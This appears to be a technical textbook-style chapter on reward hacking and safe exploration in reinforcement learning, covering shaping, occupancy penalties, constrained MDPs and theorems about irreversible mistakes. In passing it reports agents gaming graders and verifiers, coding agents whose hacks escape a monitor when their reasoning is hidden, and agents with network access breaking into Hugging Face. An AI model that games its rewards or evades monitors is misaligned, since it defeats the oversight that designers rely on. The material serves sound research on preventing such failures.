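$$F_1 + \gamma F_2 + \gamma^2 F_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F_T \;=\; \gamma^T\,\Phi_{\text{end}} - \Phi_{\text{start}}$$

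Here $F_1$ is the bonus for the first step, and $\Phi_{\text{start}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{end}}$ are the potentials of the first and last states. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total bonus for every completed episode is $-\Phi_{\text{start}}$, whatever route the agent took. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, single steps in a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its return by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to be safe.

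In CoastRunners, such a bonus would give a higher potential to states with more targets down. The boat would lose points whenever a target reappeared, so circling the lagoon would earn nothing extra.

The guarantee covers only the added potential-based bonus. If the can-collecting robot's base reward leaves out the penalty for rescues, "always search" is the best policy with or without the bonus.

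The guarantee also does not mean that the agent will learn well. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid through the single gap in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. One bonus rewarded progress towards the goal without penalising moves away from it, and the agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus. A potential based on the shortest walkable path made learning faster. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit, and agents stepped into the lava more than twice as often early in training.

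The rule about final states explains those deaths. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 in the lava, because episodes end there too. An agent halfway across therefore gained about 0.5 by stepping into the lava, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Dying is never the best policy, because the bonuses add up to the same total either way. But an agent early in training hasn't learned that yet, so a bonus that is safe from hacking can still make exploration more dangerous.

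### Staying near a known policy

If the base reward itself is flawed, designers can keep the agent close to behaviour for which they know the reward works. Laidlaw and colleagues derived such a method from their definition of a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy. They prove that

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

Here $G$ is the gain in true return over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy. Calculating it requires knowing the true reward. The gain in proxy return, $g$, is measured the same way and can be observed during training. The penalty subtracted from $g$ depends on the correlation $r$ and on χ², which measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy.

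That distance is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

If the base policy divides its time equally between two state-action pairs and the new policy spends all its time on one of them, the ratio is 2 and χ² is 1. If the new policy spends all its time on a pair that the base policy visits 1% of the time, χ² is 99. The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that visits pairs the base policy never visits.

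If $r$ is 0.6, then $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.8. For a policy that gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward at χ² = 1, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.8)/0.6, or about 0.17. A policy that gains 1.4 at χ² = 4 has a better proxy score, but its bound is (1.4 − 1.6)/0.6, or about −0.33. This policy may still improve the true reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Training therefore maximises the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

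The bound can also be negative for good policies, as in the can robot example with a base policy that chooses at random. For "always search", the bound is −0.34 and the true return does fall, by 0.29 standard deviations. For "search at high charge, recharge at low", the bound is −0.51, yet the true return rises by 0.33 standard deviations. This policy's proxy gain is too small, given its distance from the base policy, to make the bound positive. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some tasks no policy has a bound above zero, even though some policy improves both rewards.

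They tested the method on the traffic, glucose and pandemic simulators. The table shows median true returns at each method's best penalty strength. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
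| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In the traffic and glucose tasks, the occupancy penalty prevented the collapse and achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the pandemic simulator, it achieved only about 10% of the corresponding improvement.

Developers of language models already use the simpler penalty on actions, which compares the two policies' choices in each situation. It did nearly as well in the traffic task but brought no improvement in the glucose task, where the policy could save money by giving slightly less insulin each time. Every dose was close to what the base policy would have given, but the patient's glucose still drifted far outside the healthy range.

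Small changes in single actions can add up over many steps. Suppose the base policy makes an irreversible mistake once in 10,000 steps, while the trained policy makes it once in 100. The two policies almost always act alike at any one step, but after 100 steps the base policy has a 1% chance of having made the mistake and the trained policy has a 63% chance. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on changes in actions alone fail to guarantee an improvement in true return. Penalizing changes in actions is equivalent to penalizing changes in the states visited for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but the two can differ for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

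An occupancy penalty is harder to compute. The algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, then uses that network's output to estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancies. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original method trained this network too little, so agents still visited situations that the base policy never reached. More training reduced those visits. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which designers normally can't do.

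### Stopping before the true return falls

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop it early. Karwowski and colleagues assume that the designer knows a maximum angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, when both are drawn as directions in the space of occupancy measures. Their rule stops training when the proxy return gained per unit of distance falls below

$$\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

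where $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow, after removing any part that policies can't affect. Above this threshold, every possible true reward within the angle is still rising. Below it, at least one of them would fall.

The robot that searches desks and raids a fridge illustrates the rule. The angle between its proxy and its true reward is about 83 degrees, and the length of the proxy's arrow is 1.12, so the threshold is 1.11. The robot gains 1.12 per unit of distance until it searches the desks on every visit, and only 0.5 after that. The rule therefore stops it when it reaches the point of searching the desks on every visit, with a true return of −0.125 instead of −0.5. This is still far from the best possible return of 1, because stopping early doesn't change the direction in which training has moved.

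The rule prevented any fall in true return in all of Karwowski and colleagues' tests. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it protects against every possible true reward within the angle θ, although only one of them is correct. Suppose a can from the fridge were really worth half a point and the designer cautiously set θ to 30 degrees. Training would stop in the same place, with a true return of 1.19, although continuing would have raised it to 1.25.

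Setting θ too low removes the protection. If θ were guessed to be 20 degrees in the original example, the threshold would be 0.38, and the robot would keep raiding the fridge at every opportunity. Estimating the occupancy measures also takes a lot of resources in large environments.

### Planning for a reward that might be wrong

Instead of penalising distance from a base policy, an agent can prepare for the worst true reward that fits what the designer knows. Liu and colleagues consider every true reward whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ under the base policy. For each policy, they work out which of these rewards would give it the lowest return, and then train the policy to do as well as possible on that reward. With $g$ and χ² as before, the guaranteed true gain becomes

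$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

At $r$ = 0.6, the guarantee for a proxy gain of 0.9 at χ² = 1 rises from 0.17 to 0.19. For a gain of 1.4 at χ² = 4, the guarantee rises from −0.33 to only −0.30. In the paper's experiments, this method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward.

The method still needs a value for $r$, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose one. They tried several values and used the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen $r$ ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose. Considering too many possible rewards can also make the agent overcautious. One of their variants considers only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration. It loses much of its advantage when the true reward depends on a feature missing from the list.

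With a learned reward, the designer can ask how certain the reward model is. An ordinary reward model gives one score and no reliable measure of its uncertainty, so researchers often train several models and compare their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common ways to combine the scores come from one formula:

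$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Here $r$ is a model's score rather than a correlation, the average is over the models, and a smaller β makes disagreement lower the result more. Suppose three models all give answer A a score of 2, but give answer B scores of 0, 3 and 6. With a very large β, the formula gives the average, so B scores higher, with 3 against A's 2. With β close to zero, it gives the lowest score, so A scores higher, with 2 against B's 0. At β = 1, B gets about 1.05, so A still scores higher.

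*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a different measure of uncertainty. It trains a small model to predict the output of a fixed network on familiar text, and treats a large prediction error as a sign that a response is unfamiliar. Curiosity methods reward this error to make an agent explore. The caution method subtracts it from the score when choosing the best of several responses, which reduced reward hacking.

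*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards where disagreement among value estimates or among simulated human annotators is high. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, with the largest reduction in grid worlds. It assumes that the reward's error is larger where disagreement is larger.

Combining several reward models doesn't correct a mistake that they all make. The people who watched the robot hand all saw it from one camera angle, so reward models trained on their choices might all have scored it as holding the object. Models trained to count cans would all reward the can-collecting robot for searching at low charge. Liu and colleagues found that combining several reward models brought only a limited improvement in the true return of a language model.

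### Checking against a separate measure

The most direct way to choose values such as $r$ and θ is with a measure of the real task that training doesn't use. Such a measure can also show when the true reward has started to fall.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models as graders during training on medical questions, then tested the trained policies on HealthBench, a benchmark separate from both graders. With the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. The weaker grader's own scores gave no reason to stop at step 200. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

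The direction of a grader's errors matters as well as their number. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared the reward from a verifier, which checks an agent's work, with an exact true reward. When the verifier gave too much credit, its reward and the true reward diverged from the first steps. When the researchers added random errors instead, the true reward declined gradually, and the trained policy was better than the verifier's score suggested. Random errors have no consistent pattern for an agent to exploit, whereas it can learn to seek out undeserved credit.

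The share of hacked answers can grow even while true performance improves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracks the two separately by splitting the answers that a verifier accepts into correct and hacked ones. Suppose correct answers rise from 50% to 55% of all attempts while accepted hacks rise from 10% to 30%. The hacked share of accepted answers doubles from about 17% to 35%, but the policy also solves more problems. By the paper's criterion, training shows reward hacking only if correctness falls while the verifier's reward rises. Developers therefore need to measure correctness as well as count hacks.

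Robotics has fewer such checks. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, finds that researchers have hardly studied how far a policy can optimise a learned verifier before the verifier's score stops reflecting how well the robot does the task. A common safeguard is to test the verifier on robot runs with known outcomes and calculate a margin of error from its mistakes. The margin is valid only while later runs resemble those in the test. Training changes the robot's behaviour, so it can invalidate the margin while the designer still needs it.

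Researchers can also build known loopholes into a task and check automatically whether an agent uses them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this for a collection of text games. The method gives reliable counts, but only for hacks that someone has thought of.

A measure that is separate from the reward stops being an independent check and becomes another proxy if developers train on it or keep choosing whichever policy scores highest on it.

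### Can designers fix hacks one at a time?

The cases from games and robots give some support to the view that reward hacking is a series of bugs to repair. The StarCraft team changed a boundary, the tokamak team removed some coils, and Christiano and colleagues added depth cues. Each change stopped the exploit. Potential-based shaping goes further by ruling out a whole class of loops in advance. The medical experiment suggests that better graders can keep the problem small for longer.

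The other view is that optimising any proxy leads to hacking. Singha calls it "not merely an engineering flaw" but a consequence of treating an uncertain reward as the truth. Skalse and colleagues' theorem supports this view, since in their setting almost every proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. A repaired reward is usually still a proxy, so the theorem applies to it too.

But training may never reach those policies, and in about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments the true return did not rise and then fall. So it is too strong to say that optimising a proxy always leads to hacking, but designers should expect most proxies to have flaws that a strong enough search could exploit.

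Someone also has to notice an exploit before it can be fixed. Belenky and colleagues trained a small, cheap detector that caught 83% of hacks by coding agents, with false alarms on 5% of honest runs. When they removed the agents' written reasoning, the detector caught only 9%, and a version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. An agent that hacks without writing about it would be much harder to catch this way.

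Fixing hacks one at a time is reasonable in a video game, where the first exploit does no harm and someone can watch a recording of it. It is too risky for a fusion reactor, which the first exploit might damage, or for agents with network access like those that broke into Hugging Face, so designers need to set limits before training starts, even if those limits reduce performance.

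## What makes exploration unsafe

Unsafe exploration is exploration that causes unacceptable harm during learning. It can happen even when the agent's reward is correct. A walking robot's reward may correctly penalise falls, for example, but the robot still has to fall before the penalty can change its behaviour. Which harms are unacceptable depends on the setting. An office can tolerate a can-collecting robot that sometimes runs its battery flat, but a delivery robot that has to collide with vehicles to learn to avoid them would be unacceptable.

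Harm done by the finished policy is a separate problem from harm done during training. Training may wreck ten robots even if the finished policy never damages one, and testing that policy won't reveal the earlier damage. A policy may also do harm later even though its training went smoothly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward while meeting safety constraints during both training and deployment.

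### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a grid four cells high and twelve wide. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, while a detour along the top row takes 17.

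Suppose the agent explores with the epsilon-greedy method and picks a random direction one time in ten. With four directions, one step in 40 is a random step down. Over the ten cells along the edge, the chance of falling is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. An agent that keeps trying the edge route until it succeeds falls 0.29 times per episode on average. It therefore loses about 29 points per episode to save four steps.

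Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, draw different lessons from this. Both store an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward for each pair of state and action. After a step that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, each algorithm moves its estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\;\; r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s',a) \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA:}\;\; r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

In SARSA's target, $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, which is sometimes a random step off the cliff. These steps lower the value of each cell along the edge by at least 2.5 points on average, or 25 points for the whole edge, so SARSA learns to take the detour. Q-learning's target uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it, so random falls don't lower the values along the edge, and Q-learning learns the shortest route.

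Q-learning scores worse during training because it keeps falling. But once the designer switches off the random actions, Q-learning's policy reaches the goal in 13 steps and never falls. If the designer gradually reduces ε to zero, SARSA also learns the path along the edge. Someone who compared only the finished policies would have no reason to prefer SARSA.

SARSA doesn't explore safely either. Its estimates don't account for the cliff until it has fallen, so it learns to avoid only dangers it has already encountered, and the first fall from a real cliff might end the training.

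### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. It measures learning by regret, which is the reward a good policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. An algorithm succeeds if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A mistake that loses 1,000 points adds only 0.001 to the average over a million steps. But if a mistake prevents the agent from ever collecting reward again, when a good policy would have collected 1 point per step, its average regret approaches 1. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls such irreparable errors catastrophes.

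The assumption that every mistake is recoverable often takes the form of ergodicity. An environment is ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. The cliff grid is ergodic because a fall leads back to the start. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, no policy can fly a crashed helicopter back to where it started.

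Moldovan and Abbeel call an exploration policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time can get home with probability at least δ, which the designer chooses. Requiring certainty would rule out almost all exploration, since any flight has some small chance of ending in a crash.

To get home, the agent must be able to choose a return policy using what it knows. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way back is through the left gate on one and the right gate on the other. A way home exists on both maps, but the agent has to guess which gate to use. Moldovan and Abbeel count this as unsafe. They also show that labelling individual states or actions as safe isn't enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent repeats them, as it does when crossing thin ice.

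Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They tested it on a simulated rover with an elevation map of part of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. An ordinary explorer soon drove into a crater and got stuck, after which it could discover little more. Over 15,000 steps, a rover with δ = 0.98 reduced the uncertainty in its map 2.4 times as much as the ordinary explorer did, and one with δ = 0.7 reduced it 11 times as much. Setting δ to 0.7 means accepting up to a 30% chance that the rover never gets back.

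Few documented cases show real machines breaking while they learn. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that exceeding a robot's torque limits even once can damage it irreversibly, but they describe no incident. The tokamak controller described earlier put heavy strain on a real reactor, but it had already finished training, and the physicists stopped using it before anything broke. The small number of cases is weak evidence that exploration is harmless, because engineers do much of their exploration in simulators and a team that breaks a robot may see little reason to publish that.

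### Why safe learning from nothing is impossible

No algorithm can guarantee that an agent will learn to do well if the agent does not know which actions are disastrous, cannot undo a disaster, and can find out what an action does only by taking it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If a second environment swaps the two results, the agent has the same information in both environments before its first choice, so it must choose each action with the same probability in both. In at least one of them it therefore goes to Hell at least half the time, however much computing power it has.

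A third action that does nothing would let the agent stay out of Hell, but only if it knew beforehand that doing nothing was harmless. An agent that always chose this action would also never reach Heaven.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result. They study agents that eventually do as well as possible in every environment that a computer could simulate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are discounted averages on the same scale. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment ν,

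$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. From that point on, $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of the agent's policy and $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the value of the best possible policy. This standard is lenient because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent in an inescapable trap meets the standard, since nothing it could do would be better.

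The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: with probability 1, the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. In other words, no course of action secures nearly maximal reward forever. The theorem then reads:

> Let π be strongly asymptotically optimal, and let the true environment satisfy No Heaven. Then, for every event E, with probability 1, either E happens or E becomes inaccessible.

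An event is still accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring and a fixed plan, started from that situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. Otherwise, it becomes inaccessible.

Now let E be the agent's own destruction. The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every plan over and over. If it stopped trying one, it would fail in a possible environment that matches all its experience so far but pays maximal reward forever after one more try, and it has to succeed there too. But if each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-ε)^n$. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.7% after 500 tries, and it approaches zero as $n$ grows.

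The other possible outcome is that destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing most of its abilities. This reasoning doesn't apply to a chess program, which never had such means. The theorem also gives no timescale, so it doesn't predict when either outcome will occur.

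The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up on asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. A Bayesian agent, which weighs the possibilities by their probability, tries the uncertain action early. If a try at step 100 still gives 0, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and further tries aren't worth giving up the certain 0.5. The agent may miss out on a lot of reward by stopping, but stopping is sensible when exploration can kill.

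Epsilon-greedy agents are not asymptotically optimal in general environments, but with a fixed ε they also repeat every short sequence of actions in any situation that keeps recurring. The same survival calculation therefore applies to them.

### Knowing something beforehand

The argument fails if the agent starts with some knowledge of what is dangerous. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had an elevation map. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that needs only a set of starting points known to be safe. It explores outwards from them, taking only actions that it has already determined to be safe and that leave it able to return.

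*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) works out how much a cautious agent can achieve without a map or a helper. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either does nothing, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy works in one familiar situation and that doing nothing is always harmless, which is true for a parked robot but not for a helicopter in flight.

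Liaw and Plaut also assume that the policy's reward changes gradually, by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between situations. Suppose $L$ is 2 and the policy earns 0.5 in the familiar situation. Then it can't lose anything within a distance of 0.25, and at a distance of 1 it can lose at most 1.5. Because potential losses are limited nearby, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm tries the policy only within a trusted region and stops wherever the results already show harm. If all situations come from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret goes to zero.

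They also prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution is not always sufficient. If all $T$ situations lie at distance $T$ from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret will vanish. A single try could lose $LT - 1$ points, while never trying could forgo $T$ points, and the agent cannot tell which case it is in.

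### Warning signs and demonstrations

Gradual change also gives warning, because mild harm appears before severe harm. People rely on this when they learn. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice helicopter pilot who lifts barely off the ground, sets down again, and for a while stays low enough to land safely by cutting the power.

The cliff grid has no such warnings. An agent loses 1 point for moving to a cell on the edge, as it does for any other safe cell, and 100 points if it then steps down. Whether an agent gets a warning can also depend on how designers describe its situation. An agent that senses its distance from the edge could treat a short distance as a warning, while one that senses only its grid coordinates could not. Near misses might help too, but Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues leave learning from bad but survivable experiences to future work.

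An agent can learn by watching demonstrations instead of only by trying actions itself. In a small, unchanging environment, it could take only actions that it has seen a person take in the same state. But Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that an agent in a complex environment almost never sees exactly the same state twice. It has to judge which states are similar enough, and a wrong judgement can be disastrous.

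Demonstrations have an advantage over a supervisor who steps in to stop dangerous actions. The supervisor has to recognise the danger in time, whereas a demonstrator may avoid it without knowing that it exists.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that can ask for help, usually from a person, can get a demonstration when it needs one. Cohen and colleagues designed such an agent, called Mentee, which lets a mentor act for it with a probability that depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with traps where an agent loses 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps and outscored both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell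 into traps.

Mentee has a guarantee on its rewards but not on its safety. It explores as safely as its mentor, but it can still end up in a disaster when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent addresses this by planning for the worst case. It ranks many models of how the world might work by probability and takes the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β. It then picks the policy whose worst case across those models is best. It asks the mentor to act if every policy has a worst case of zero, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

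To see why this prevents disasters, take any event E that has never happened. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No experience can refute this model before E happens. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, any action that causes E has a worst case of zero, so the agent avoids it. The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

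$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent gives to the true model at the start, and $c_E$ is the starting probability of the zero-reward variant divided by $w(\mu)$.

The guarantee can require β to be very close to 1. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.001 and $c_E$ is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999, and β = 0.95 guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter note that mentor-led training beforehand would raise the probability of the true model. The theorem also assumes that the true model is on the agent's list and that a computer can recognise E within set limits on time and memory. The calculation is intractable with a realistic list of models.

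*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces calculations over world models with the assumption that a mentor's advice carries over to similar situations, and more reliably the more similar they are. Even this isn't enough in general. If the agent asks for help in a share of steps that shrinks to zero, its chance of a catastrophe provably approaches 100% in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The range of situations can contain so many separate regions that the agent never asks about most of them. It has to guess in those regions, and small risks from wrong guesses add up over many steps.

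A positive result holds if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the standard setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. The agent then follows its best guess in familiar situations and asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. As the number of steps $T$ grows, its added risk over the mentor's and the fraction of steps on which it asks both go to zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments that never reset.

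The price is a large number of questions. In the 2025 version, the bound on questions grows as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, over a million steps this comes to 3% of steps for one dimension, 10% for two and 53% for ten. Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so a reckless mentor produces a reckless agent. The method also needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say that it isn't ready for practical use.

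### How little a clean record proves

Without such guarantees, designers may point to a record of trials in which nothing went wrong. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $N$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

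A policy that completes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 trials. A designer needs about three million trials without a failure to show that a policy fails less than once in a million trials.

Even this calculation is too optimistic for an agent in training, because it assumes that every trial tests the same policy under the same conditions. Training changes the policy after every few trials, and exploration leads the agent into new situations. For example, a thousand safe flights close to the ground provide no such bound for the first flight at full height.

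## Methods for exploring safely

A record without accidents is weak evidence that an agent is safe, so designers who must avoid accidents need to set limits on harm before training starts. They can cap a policy's average harm or check each action before the agent takes it. Both approaches need someone to supply knowledge in advance, because an agent that starts with none cannot recognise its first disastrous action before taking it.

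### Putting a limit on cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $C$ and a limit $d$ to an ordinary decision problem. The designer measures the cost separately from the reward, and the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the return and $J_C$ is the expected discounted cost, calculated the same way. A designer who worries about several kinds of harm can give each one its own cost and limit.

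Suppose the can robot's reward is one point per can, with no penalty for rescues. The designer gives each rescue a cost of 1 and allows at most 0.1 rescues per step. With "always search", the robot collects 1.55 cans per step but has 0.225 rescues, while with "search at high charge, recharge at low" it collects 1.38 cans and has none. The best policy within the limit mixes the two by searching 54% of the time at low charge and recharging otherwise. The robot spends 37% of its discounted time at low charge, and half of its searches there end in a rescue, so it has 0.37 × 0.54 × 0.5, or 0.1, rescues per step, which is the limit. It collects 1.46 cans per step.

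Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman with proving in 1999 that a finite problem of this kind always has an optimal policy that doesn't change over time, although that policy may have to choose actions at random, as it does here. If the transition probabilities are known and the problem is small, linear programming can find this policy exactly, because reward and cost are both weighted sums over the occupancy measure.

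An agent in training doesn't know those probabilities, so most algorithms put a price on cost instead. The price λ (lambda), called a Lagrange multiplier, turns the two goals into one quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For a fixed λ, the agent simply trains on the reward $R - \lambda C$. After each round of training, the algorithm changes the price according to how far the cost was from the limit:

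$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The step size α sets how fast the price changes. For the can robot, suppose α is 2 and each round of training finds the best policy for the current price.

| Round | Price λ | Best policy at low charge | Rescues per step | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Search | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Search | 0.225 | 0.50 |
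| 3 | 0.50 | Search | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | Search | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | Recharge | 0 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.80 | Recharge | 0 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.60 | Search | 0.225 | 0.85 |

The robot breaks the limit in the first four rounds because the penalty for a rescue starts at zero and rises only after the robot exceeds the limit. Searching at low charge stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 0.76 cans. The penalty then gradually falls until searching is worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over many rounds, the robot needs 0.1 rescues per step, but it never settles on a policy with that rate. A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually, so the swings are usually smoother, but the penalty still lags behind the behaviour.

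Starting with a high penalty weight doesn't fully solve the problem. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried an initial weight of 1,000 on two simple tasks in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. The agents stayed within the limit, but their returns were sometimes much lower. In another task, a simulated four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until about round 350, when it learned to run. Its violations then rose sharply, faster than the penalty weight could increase.

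A fixed penalty is also hard to choose. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot pursued reward and ran up a huge total penalty, while with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The can robot has the same problem, since every fixed penalty below 0.76 gives 0.225 rescues per step and every penalty above it gives none.

### What an average limit permits

Researchers often test these methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around hazards and incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. Earlier work on it used a cost limit of 25 per episode, according to *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023). A policy with 99 episodes at zero cost and one at 2,500 averages 25, so it meets the limit, as does a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode. The two may be equally acceptable if cost measures scratched paint, but not if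 a cost of 2,500 means that the robot ran someone over.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticises the standard measure on these grounds and proposes also measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. This distinguishes a robot that occasionally clips a hazard from one that stays inside it.

A strict enough limit on the average can still control rare disasters. Suppose each collision counts as 1, no matter when in the episode it happens, and the average total per episode must not exceed 0.01. At most 1% of episodes can then contain a collision, because each episode with a collision has a total of at least 1. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe limiting the average in this way as a cautious method of limiting the probability that anything goes wrong in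 an episode, which is hard to limit directly.

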